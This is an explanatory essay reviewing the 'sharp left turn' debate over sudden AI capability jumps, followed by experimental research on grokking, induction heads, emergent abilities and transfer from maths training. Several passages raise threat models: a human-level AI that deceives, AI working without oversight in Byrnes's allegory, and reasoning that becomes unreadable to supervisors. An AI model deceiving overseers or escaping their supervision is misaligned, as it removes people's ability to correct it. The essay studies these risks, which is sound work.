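Pope argues that animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die. The next generation inherits genes, which selection has changed only slightly. Once humans could pass on part of their learning through culture, knowledge could build up across generations faster than genes change.

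Pope estimates the difference in speed by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years contain about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes about 1.26 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. If culture keeps one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still adds the equivalent of about 126,000 updates per generation. Pope rounds this to a 100,000-fold advantage over biological evolution.

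The estimate treats one brain update and one generation of selection as equally informative. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more, but selection can change how common many genes are at the same time, so perhaps each generation should count as 1,000 updates. Culture would still be 126 times faster. On Pope's original count, the advantage disappears only if culture keeps less than about one part in 1.26 billion of what each generation learns. The exact multiple means little, but culture would still be much faster even if the estimate contained very large errors.

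On this account, brains improved smoothly, but this mattered little until culture could preserve what they learned. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of splitting it among millions of small models and deleting each one.

Little computation is lost when developers start a new model from scratch, as they usually do, even though this resembles a generation dying. Each leading model uses much more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + …, or one-ninth, as much as the newest one. Recovering all of it would add 11 percent, compared with the factor of about a billion that Pope sees in human evolution.

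Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop, and Pope thinks the results are discouraging. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on its inner loop. Later work removed almost all of that inner computation and got about the same performance.

For an AI developer to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, Pope says, the developer would have to do three things:

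- build an inner learner whose own training signal makes no mention of what people want;
- give it billions of times as much optimization power as the outer process;
- let it run without any supervision or intervention by the outer process.

He compares this to a company whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can't learn anything from its safety record, because none of them would build a car that way.

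Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. AI systems might do AI research, with progress speeding up sharply once they contribute more than people do. They might also seek out their own training data. To improve at bioengineering, for example, an AI might repeatedly gather and analyse biological data at very high speed. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the jump in human capabilities, since neither would suddenly introduce a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Developers could also study both with experiments on existing systems. He expects the gains to be less general too, because skill in a new domain usually requires data from that domain.

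Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, answered that the three conditions look less absurd if the outer process is the whole world instead of one developer. Many groups train AI systems, some of these groups care little about safety, and one group's new training run could produce abilities that no earlier run had. Pope replied that no developer would suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than its predecessors. Byrnes called this a straw man because he meant better algorithms and new ways of learning. Pope then agreed that jumps from these sources were more likely, and said his essay was mainly about whether evolution gives evidence for them.

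Another reader objected that Soares had never relied on a sudden increase in optimization power. According to this reader, Soares expects a change because a system at human level, however it got there, can reflect, deceive and have insights that nobody has had before. Pope's explanation of the past doesn't refute this argument, but it removes much of the support that the human example would otherwise give it.

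### Whether anyone knows what caused the jump

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thought Pope's history was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals already pass on a good deal without genes. Parents teach and offspring imitate, mothers affect their young through hormones and the womb, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. In monkeys, about 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the cortex respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another do the same thing, which looks like a lot of machinery for learning by imitation. If passing on more of what parents learned was so valuable, it is unclear why monkeys missed out on most of the benefit.

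Kulveit suspects that something else changed first and made it worthwhile to pass on more. Ideas might have begun to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, starting a second kind of evolution that led to fire, symbols and trade. Large social groups might have favoured people who could model other minds, or people might have in effect domesticated themselves. He warns against inferring the cause from the result. For example, chihuahuas are far more harmless than wolves, but their ancestors didn't become chihuahuas because of a hidden surplus of harmlessness.

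Pope replied that the older channels were full. Suppose genes add one unit of useful information per generation, and parents can also teach each generation the same 50 units but no more. After 1,000 generations, teaching has still added only 50 units, for a total of 1,050. If each generation could instead add ten units to what it passes on, the total would grow eleven times as fast as with genes alone and reach 11,000.

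This deals with the beaver dams but does not explain what removed the limit in humans. If a small change to the brain removed it, then Pope's account includes what Yudkowsky was pointing to, a small addition with very wide effects. That addition would explain the timing of these effects, while the large store of wasted learning would account for their size.

Another reader illustrates the same difficulty with a thought experiment about how capable a species could eventually become if parents passed on all their knowledge perfectly to their young. Meerkats with all their ancestors' knowledge might just be meerkats that do everything 30 percent better. A species therefore needs a brain that can use the knowledge as well as a way to pass it on, and nobody knows whether this limit on capability rose smoothly as hominins evolved.

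In Kulveit's thought experiment, anyone who repeats exactly the right 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. That is only as much information as 16 typed characters, so our ancestors could have had ample capacity to pass it on for millions of years. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings, and fitness doesn't rise until somebody finds the right one. He thinks symbolic language could have been a discovery of this kind. If so, the human jump came from a chance discovery, which is harder to rule out for AI than a billionfold waste of learning.

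Pope concluded that evolution gives no reason to expect a jump in AI if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI. Kulveit denies that we understand the mechanism, but he shares Pope's distrust of strong conclusions from evolution, including conclusions in favour of a jump.

The odds from Christiano's argument show what follows if the first condition is merely uncertain. Pope effectively sets *p* near 1: a jump was almost bound to happen in humans, whether or not intelligence is lumpy. Suppose instead that he is right about the mechanism with some probability, and that otherwise a jump had only a 5 percent chance unless intelligence is lumpy. Someone who started at 20 percent for lumpiness would then end up as follows:

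| Confidence in Pope's mechanism | Probability of lumpiness after seeing the human jump |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 0% | 83% |

The confidence in the left column has to come from evidence other than the jump itself, such as what biologists know about brains and inheritance, because otherwise the jump would be counted twice.

Pope's conclusion that human evolution provides no evidence for a jump in AI capabilities is too strong. It requires near certainty about what caused the human jump, and Kulveit gives good reasons for doubt. The original argument is still weakened, because brains learn so much faster than genes evolve that this difference probably explains part of the human jump. At confidence levels near the middle of the table, human evolution is weak evidence that AI capabilities will jump.

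In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz also objected to Pope's standard of evidence. He argued that if we had to ignore every precedent whose mechanism we understood and which didn't carry over directly to AI, we would have to give up most arguments from history. He added that if civilization had developed through millions of years of steady gains, people would surely have counted that as evidence against a sharp turn, so the actual history must count as evidence for one.

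The principle is correct, but it doesn't determine how strongly the actual history counts as evidence. Pope answered that such a slow civilization was close to impossible, given his understanding of how learning works. If a slow history was almost impossible whether or not intelligence is lumpy, then seeing a fast one should hardly change anyone's mind.

Mowshowitz also thought that both of Pope's routes to a fast takeoff described the human mechanism. He compared AI systems that do AI research to people working out how to educate other people, and AI systems that gather training data to people preparing lessons for their children. Pope saw little similarity in the research case, because humans have never been able to redesign their own brains, and moderate similarity in the data case. He argued that the right test is whether the causes are arranged in the same way, not how similar the cases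 are, and that in AI there is no large store of wasted learning behind either route.

Mowshowitz's comparison is still useful for the data route, because it suggests a loop that can run for a long time without any change in the learner's design. It doesn't show that the loop would start with a jump.

### A designer who leaves

Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions, so *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) replaces evolution with an imaginary demigod called Ev, who is clever but can't see the future. About 100,000 years ago, Ev designs humans with a powerful ability to learn during their lives and a set of innate drives, such as hunger and an aversion to pain. She tests some of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she wants, then leaves and returns in 2025.

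Ev stands for the programmers, and a human lifetime of learning stands for the training of an AI. Her absence stands for a period in which AI systems work things out for themselves, without people following or approving the details of what they do. The design never changes in the story, so Pope's objection about how slowly genes change compared with how fast brains learn doesn't apply.

Ev has also designed wasps, trees and many other species, and always checks on them after 5,000 generations. When one surprises her, it is usually because something outside it has changed, such as the climate. Occasionally a species changes its own surroundings, for example by digging holes that slowly alter the soil. Humans have done this on a scale she had never seen before. They invented things that weren't available when she tested them, and each invention made others possible.

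Byrnes attributes this to people's combined ability to generate ideas, select the better ones, and build on those. He thinks Pope paid too much attention to how ideas pass between generations and too little to selection and accumulation. Byrnes's explanation also answers the claim that the human jump was a single release of wasted learning. He is confident that Ev would be even more shocked the next time if she went away for another 100,000 years.

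The story is better evidence that capabilities can generalize far than that they do so suddenly. If Ev had visited every thousand years, about 88 of her 100 visits would have come before farming, and each time she would have seen people living by hunting and gathering. She could have intervened on any of those visits but would have had few obvious reasons to.

Byrnes expects AI to gain all three abilities at some point, but he doesn't insist that the turn will be very sharp. He thinks it will probably be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, and he worries that people will waste that time.

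He accepts that supervision is the most important difference between Ev and real developers. She stayed on Mount Olympus while people did as they liked, but developers can watch an AI as it works, check samples of its output and stop it. He gives less weight to testing before release, because an AI that keeps learning will meet ideas and options that no test included, just as Ev's tests were accurate for the Africa of 100,000 years ago but did not cover video games.

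### Long reasoning and self-play

When Pope wrote in 2023, developers hadn't yet released models trained to reason at length before answering. Training one involves an inner process, in which the model writes out long chains of reasoning on hard problems, and an outer process, which adjusts the network to favor chains that reach the right answer. A reader later asked Pope whether very long chains of reasoning largely met his three conditions.

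Hypothetical figures show why the question is a good one. Suppose each adjustment uses 1,000 problems with 16 attempts at each, and each attempt is 50,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model produces one at a time). Counting each token as an inner step and each adjustment as an outer step, there would be 800 million inner steps per outer step, close to Pope's estimate of 1.26 billion for a human life.

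But these steps belong to 16,000 separate attempts that can't learn from each other. At two updates a second, 50,000 steps is about seven hours of a human life, not 20 years. The steps also leave the network unchanged, whereas experience changes a brain. Another reader pointed out that training can use the content of the reasoning as well as the result, whereas genes can't record what an animal saw. The next attempt also starts from the adjusted network, not an untrained one. This reader thought the supervision might weaken if models came to reason in a form that people couldn't read.

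Even so, this kind of training discards a lot of information. Marking an attempt right or wrong gives at most one bit, so the 16,000 attempts, with their 800 million tokens of reasoning, yield at most 16,000 bits about which reasoning worked. Models lose even more in ordinary use. Kulveit pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 did not retain what a user had explained to it once the user opened a new chat. One of Pope's readers replied in his defense that developers then used far more computing power to train models than to run them, so saving everything a model learned in use would add little. That reply gets weaker as developers use more computing power for long reasoning. An overhang like the one Pope found in human evolution is therefore more plausible now than when he wrote, though nothing suggests that it approaches a factor of a billion.

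Self-play fits the evolutionary comparison much less well. AlphaZero played games against itself, trained on them and continued with the improved network, so it had no lost learning to recover. It still went from random to superhuman play within days, as Byrnes pointed out in his reply to Pope. A system can evidently improve very fast without the mechanism that Pope thinks produced the human jump. Pope answered that the rules of chess determine who won each game, and that nobody has a comparable way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better.

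## Experiments on sudden learning in neural networks

Human evolution happened once, but researchers can train a small network hundreds of times, save it at every stage of training and examine its internal workings. In many of these experiments, the network does badly on new problems for a long time and then abruptly becomes good at them. Nearly all the networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots.

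### Grokking

The best-known case is grokking, in which a network starts to succeed on new examples long after it has memorized its training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic that wraps around as it does on a clock, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, but with 97 hours instead of 12. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the data did not include the fact that 5 comes after 4.

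Division on this clock has 9,312 possible equations. The researchers trained the network on half of them and tested it on the rest. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, but showed almost no ability to solve the others until about step 100,000. It took close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right. The improvement came very late, but it wasn't necessarily quick, because it could have been spread over several hundred thousand steps.

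The wait depends heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, when the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of the equations, each percentage point removed lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, going from 30 percent to 25 would make the wait five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the scores on the training equations and on new ones rose more or less together. For a few complicated operations, the network never generalized in the time available, even when it trained on 95 percent of the equations.

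*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) later produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The long delay before generalization therefore results partly from how the network is trained, and can often be avoided.

### What happens during the wait

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out exactly how one of these networks does its sums. They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turned out to add by rotation:

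1. It turns each number into an angle. Imagine a dial with 113 marks, where 100 is a pointer turned 100 marks from the top and 20 is a pointer turned 20 marks. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine.
2. It adds the angles, using the school formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching one for sines. A pointer turned 100 marks and then 20 more passes the top and stops at 7, which is the right answer on this clock.
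3. It scores every possible answer *c* by turning the pointer back *c* marks and taking the cosine. The score is highest when the pointer returns exactly to the top, so 7 wins.
4. It does this on five dials at once and adds up the scores.

The pointers on the five dials move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit. One dial alone barely separates right answers from wrong ones. On the 14-mark dial, for example, an answer that is off by 8 moves the pointer 112 marks, almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If all five dials count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, while the right answer scores 5.

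Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network relied on five particular frequencies by deleting parts of its output. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 percent.

Once the researchers knew the method, they measured how much the network relied on it at each stage of training. They deleted the five dials from earlier versions of the network and checked how much worse each version did on its training pairs. A version that had only memorized the pairs would do almost as well without the dials. The network memorized for the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied more and more on rotation, but its error on new pairs stayed high. The memorized answers faded and the error on new pairs suddenly dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000.

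Weight decay, a setting that constantly shrinks the network's parameters, drives this. Rotation works with smaller parameters than a memorized table does, so the shrinking disrupts it less. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked.

In this network, a general method gradually replaced a patchwork, a process that the 2023 review of Soares's post could only suggest. The network progressed steadily for thousands of passes before the test score reflected it. But Nanda and colleagues took the five dials from the finished network, so nobody could have used this measure to warn of the change beforehand. They also had no way to predict when the test score would change.

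Networks trained with different settings can learn a different method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later researchers found networks that add with another circuit, which they named the Pizza to distinguish it from the Clock described here. The paper looks for one abstract algorithm behind such circuits.

### Induction heads

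The clearest sudden change in ordinary language models involves in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text to predict what comes next without changing its parameters. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers throughout their training.

Transformers contain attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier words. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached another "Mrs". A head in an earlier layer has already given each word information about the word before it. The induction head uses this information to find the word that followed the earlier "Mrs", and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next. This works for any pair of words, including random pairs that never occurred in training.

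To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text and the 50th. Early in training, models typically gave the correct token at most 1.16 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. During a short period between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this ratio rose to about 1.5, where it stayed. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for large models came perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the way through training.

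The evidence that induction heads caused the improvement is strong for small models. The mechanism needs two heads in sequence, and models with only one layer never showed the sudden improvement. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could do both jobs, one-layer models showed it too. In small models built only from attention, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is only that the heads and the improvement appeared together, sometimes with just 15 saved versions of a model to compare.

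This is the most general of the sudden changes in these experiments, because repetition occurs in texts on every subject. But the mechanism is mostly a sophisticated form of copying, and it made some predictions worse. For example, where "Mrs Potter" first appeared in the story, models were more likely after the change to predict "Mrs Dursley" again.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified setting, the time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the time. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network that had to choose among five labels first learned to guess between the two in its prompt, then suddenly reached 99.99 percent accuracy.

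*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the suddenness. The researchers tested ten separately trained models at each of five sizes from Pythia, a family of open language models. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated string of digits. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all those with 160 million parameters or more did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though models of the same size learned it at very different times.

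Baherwani and colleagues then took a model from just before its jump and gave it the attention patterns that 16 of its heads had just after. This alone recovered most of the improvement. Repeating the string takes one head to track the previous token and another to copy. This is a small-scale example of a method whose parts are useless alone, which would help explain why the ability appears abruptly. In an artificial task where the correct attention pattern was known, the researchers nudged the heads towards it, and the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

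### Training on enough different tasks

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that varied training pushes a learner towards a general method. Two groups have tested a similar claim by changing only the number of tasks.

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled all the images in the same random way and shuffled the labels, so every 3 might be labeled 7. The network received a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next image.

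When trained on few tasks, the network memorized them and gained nothing from the examples it was given. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognize which memorized task it was doing. With at least 8,192 tasks, a large enough network could learn new tasks from the examples, and could also learn from other kinds of image. The table compares its accuracy after 99 examples with that of a network trained on the same examples by ordinary gradient descent. Guessing would give about 10 percent.

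| Images | Transformer trained on digit tasks | Ordinary gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 74% | 70% |
| Clothing | 62% | 51% |
| Japanese characters | 53% | 38% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 19% | 15% |
| House numbers in street photographs | 15% | 10% |

The transformer's parameters stayed fixed while it learned from these images, so it was using a learning procedure it had acquired in training. It is a small example of an inner learner, and on these tests it learned faster than the method that had trained it. It did badly on photographs, mainly because it lacked relevant knowledge. When Kirsch and colleagues processed the photographs beforehand with a network that already recognized objects, the transformer's accuracy on animals and vehicles rose to about 45 percent.

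Training often seemed to stall for a long time. In one run, the error barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. When the researchers used the same label shuffle for part of every batch, the delay disappeared and the network moved smoothly from memorizing to learning. They suspect that natural data, including language, also contain easy parts that help in this way. If so, general learning may arrive more gradually in language models than in experiments with uniformly hard tasks.

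In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a problem whose best possible answers they could calculate. The problem resembles working out prices from receipts. A shop sells eight goods, and each receipt gives the quantities and a slightly inaccurate total, but no prices. The network sees up to 16 receipts from one shop and predicts each total from the receipts before it.

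The network can do this in two ways. It can memorize the price list of every shop in its training data and use the lists that best fit the receipts, or it can calculate the prices with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for shops it has never seen. Memorizing gives slightly better predictions for the training shops.

With up to 64 shops, the network relied on memory. As the number grew, it gradually shifted towards calculating, and by about 32,768 shops it did almost as well on new shops as possible. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 shops, more receipts from the same shops made the network rely more on memory, while above it, more receipts made the network calculate more, even though remembering would have reduced its training error.

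For any fixed amount of data, the change was smooth. It became sharper as the data increased, and Raventós and colleagues infer that it would be abrupt only with unlimited data. Some networks below the threshold moved towards calculating early in training, then went back to remembering.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of goods doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, even though the number of possible price lists grows exponentially. This supports the argument for a common method, since a network can learn a general procedure from a tiny fraction of the possible cases. But a smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 shops, perhaps because it had less capacity to memorize. More capacity can therefore delay the move to a general method.

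These experiments measured crossovers at thousands of tasks, unlike the invented example, which put the crossover at 25 domains. However, the new tasks were all variations on a single problem that the researchers designed. Learning to find any set of eight prices teaches a network nothing about handwriting. Raventós and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to count the tasks in a large body of text.

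Varied data do not always lead a network to a shared method. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes small language models trained on the same kind of content in several codes. The models learned each code largely separately, which left less capacity for the others, even after they had quickly learned to translate between the codes. The paper also shows that a network can share what it learns across codes, but standard training did not produce such a network.

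### Emergent abilities and how people score them

Developers also see sudden changes when they compare models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Such an ability can't be predicted just by extending the trend from smaller models, which would make a sharp left turn hard to predict.

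Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Average tokens right out of ten | Whole answers right |
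| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising accuracy per token from 0.5 to 0.7 barely changes the final score, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts the score from 11 percent to 60 percent. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with 0.5 accuracy per token gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will probably score zero on a 200-question test and seem to have no ability.

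Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for each correct digit in addition problems, larger models improved gradually and predictably. This explains many of the sudden jumps in the graphs, but a jump can still be real in practice because some tasks require every digit to be right. For example, a bill payment doesn't arrive if one of the ten digits in the account number is wrong.

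The choice of scoring method doesn't explain every sudden improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answer on multiple-choice exams, which can rise smoothly. Performance still began to improve only after the models' general error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticizes the test that Schaeffer and colleagues used for emergence. Under that test, scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent from four increasingly large models would not count as emergence.

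### Differences between training runs

Chance explains some of the remaining jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks had the same design and training method, but different random starting parameters. At many sizes, they split into one group that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

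The share of networks that succeeded rose fairly steadily with size. Suppose the share is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five increasing sizes. A developer who trains one network of each size might see two failures followed by three successes, and conclude that networks gain the ability at the third size. Another developer using the same methods might, by chance, see the jump at the second size or the fourth.

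Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. No network with a single layer could do the longer sums, however wide it was. But some networks succeeded at well below the size at which most did. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model of that size can't learn something, and frontier developers can rarely afford to repeat a large training run.

In another experiment, 80 networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a rule based only on word order. Most of the larger networks applied the grammatical rule to nearly every new sentence. Some applied the word-order rule to nearly every one, even though 90 percent of the other sentences in the training data favoured the grammatical rule.

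Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on a real language model. They partly reset Qwen2.5, an open model with 500 million parameters, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. The results again fell into two groups, but the groups differed mainly in whether the model had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Even in the more successful group, many versions did little better than guessing.

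### Generalization that comes and goes

A network can stop using a general method after finding it. Baherwani and colleagues saw no such reversals on their tasks, but Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found many in larger models. They tested saved versions of OLMo 3, an open language model, on questions for which a superficial pattern gives the wrong answer.

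In one test, the model sees 32 simple arithmetic problems whose answers run in order from 1 to 32, followed by 68 − 62. It answers 33 if it follows the pattern and 6 if it does the arithmetic. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 got 81 percent of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82 percent after 2.21 trillion.

The model's scores on ordinary tests hardly changed throughout, so it had probably not forgotten how to subtract. Instead, it swung between subtracting and following the pattern when the two conflicted. The swings also appear in the probabilities that the model gives to each answer, so the scoring method doesn't explain them. Averaging five saved versions of the model reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

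Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial methods compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training data determine which prevails. In a small follow-up experiment, they selected training data by their effect in the original run and could keep the model on either behaviour on this one test.

The swings can also affect a finished model. Wen and colleagues took two versions of a model, saved after 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens of training, and gave both the same further training in mathematics. The earlier version then scored 36 percent on a set of hard science questions, while the later one scored 30 percent.

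These results fit poorly with Soares's picture of a well that learners slide into and stay in, because this model was still switching in and out of general behaviour after trillions of tokens of training. But larger models generalized more often than smaller ones, which sometimes followed the superficial pattern throughout training, so the pull towards general methods may get stronger with size.

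### One skill or many

The strongest form of the sharp left turn requires many unrelated abilities to generalize at once. Wen and colleagues checked whether a version of OLMo 3 that generalized on one set of questions also generalized on others of the same kind. The correlation was usually low. It was only 0.43 even between two collections of film reviews, though correlations were higher in larger models.

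If a model learns skills at unrelated times, its overall performance will look smooth even if it learns every skill suddenly. For example, a model that learned 1,000 skills, each in an instant, at random moments during 100 days of training would gain about ten a day, and its average score would rise by about one percentage point a day. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports this sort of pattern in real models, whose overall error falls smoothly while their error on individual pieces of text suddenly rises or falls.

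A sudden change in many skills at once should be visible in the overall error. Olsson and colleagues found a small bump in the error when induction heads formed, and no other bump during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several measures, including word length and vocabulary, but these all describe the same model's text, so the jumps could reflect one change in how it writes.

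Overall error, however, mostly reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text, and an ability to plan long projects might barely affect it. The controlled experiments are more precise because their designers choose one family of tasks and know what a general solution looks like. They can detect an abrupt change within that family, but they can't show whether a model would improve at chemistry, law and logistics together. To find that out, researchers would have to test the model on unrelated subjects at many points in the same training run, give credit for partial progress, and repeat the run several times to rule out coincidence.

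## Whether training in one domain improves others

Researchers have run simpler versions of this test by training a language model on one subject, usually mathematics, and measuring how its scores on other subjects change. If the model improves at subjects it wasn't trained on, that supports claim 1, that capabilities generalize far. If its scores on many subjects rise together, that also supports claim 1a.

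The experiments mostly compare two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes correct ones more likely.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 maths problems. Reinforcement learning raised its programming score from 30 to 41 percent and its score on graduate-level science questions from 43 to 58 percent, while its instruction-following score stayed at about 70 percent. Training the model by imitation instead improved its science score almost as much, but its programming score fell to 22 percent and its instruction-following score to 42 percent. The researchers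 found a similar difference between the two methods in more than 20 released models, and concluded that reinforcement learning on maths generalizes well to other subjects.

A later experiment with the same base model and the same collection of problems was less encouraging. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also trained a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. These are some of their scores, in percent:

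| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, reinforcement | Qwen, imitation | Gemma before | Gemma, reinforcement | Gemma, imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 14 | 25 | 49 | 17 | 22 | 24 |
| Programming | 29 | 35 | 19 | 31 | 31 | 9 |
| Graduate-level science | 42 | 47 | 56 | 38 | 36 | 33 |
| Planning | 54 | 66 | 62 | 69 | 65 | 50 |
| Using software tools | 31 | 23 | 4 | 43 | 53 | 9 |
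| Following instructions | 66 | 60 | 22 | 69 | 68 | 24 |
| Questions about a passage | 12 | 54 | 2 | 52 | 79 | 2 |

Reinforcement learning on maths made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effect on Gemma. If maths training improved one general method that all these skills depended on, planning and tool use should have improved together. These results count against claim 1a, at least for short training runs on models much smaller than the leading ones.

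Some of the largest changes probably have little to do with skill. The reading comprehension test compares the words in the model's answer with those in a short reference answer, so a model that understands the passage but rambles gets a low score. Qwen's rise from 12 to 54 percent may mostly reflect less rambling. Some of the losses look artificial too. Random guessing would get about half the answers right on a yes-or-no test of spotting false statements, but after imitation training both models scored exactly zero, evidently because they had stopped answering in the expected form.

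The planning scores show how much this can distort a measurement of transfer. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model scored 11 percent when Huan and colleagues tested it and 54 percent when Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested it on the same planning benchmark. Both groups measured about 65 percent afterwards. The measured gain in planning from training on maths was therefore 55 points or 12, depending on how the researchers ran the test.

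### Why imitation does more damage

Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model already produces at least occasionally, so it tends to make small changes. Imitation pushes the model towards another model's wording at every step, including habits unrelated to maths. Huan and colleagues asked their trained models to write an email resigning from a job. The model trained by reinforcement learning differed from the original model in 14 word choices, and the one trained by imitation differed in 158. Many of the new words were "Wait" and "Hmm", which are more appropriate in a long calculation than in an email.

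Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the difference with a mathematical model in which a network first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose a network sets up an equation 60 percent of the time, tries examples 30 percent and draws a table 10 percent. In training, equations and examples work, but tables don't. In the limit, reinforcement learning drops the tables and keeps the two-to-one ratio of equations to examples, so equations rise to 67 percent and examples to 33 percent. If the network instead imitates a teacher that always tries examples, it ends up using only examples.

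On a task from another subject that needs an equation, reinforcement learning raises the network's chance of success from 60 to 67 percent, while imitation lowers it to zero. On a task that needs a table, both methods lower the chance of success. This explains how the same training can help with one subject and hurt another. It also explains why imitation harmed Gemma more broadly than the smaller Qwen, since the worked solutions came from a larger Qwen model, whose habits were closer to the smaller Qwen's than to Gemma's.

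*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found a similar split within mathematics. A model that practised finding counterexamples to false theorems also improved on standard maths tests, but only after the reinforcement learning stage.

### Which subjects benefit

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5 on each of six subjects, using 3,000 problems per subject, and did this at two model sizes. Scores in maths, programming and science rose readily after training in other subjects, but scores in logic puzzles, reading tables and predicting what a program will do hardly rose unless the model was trained on those tasks directly.

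Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the first three subjects benefit because pretraining, the model's initial training on a huge collection of text, included so much about them. Difficulty may matter too, since practice in other subjects raised scores on the harder maths and programming tests considerably less than on the easier ones. When they trained the smaller model on difficult maths problems instead of a full mixture, its score on a hard maths competition rose from 16 to 22 percent, but its score on simple programming fell from 82 to 73 percent.

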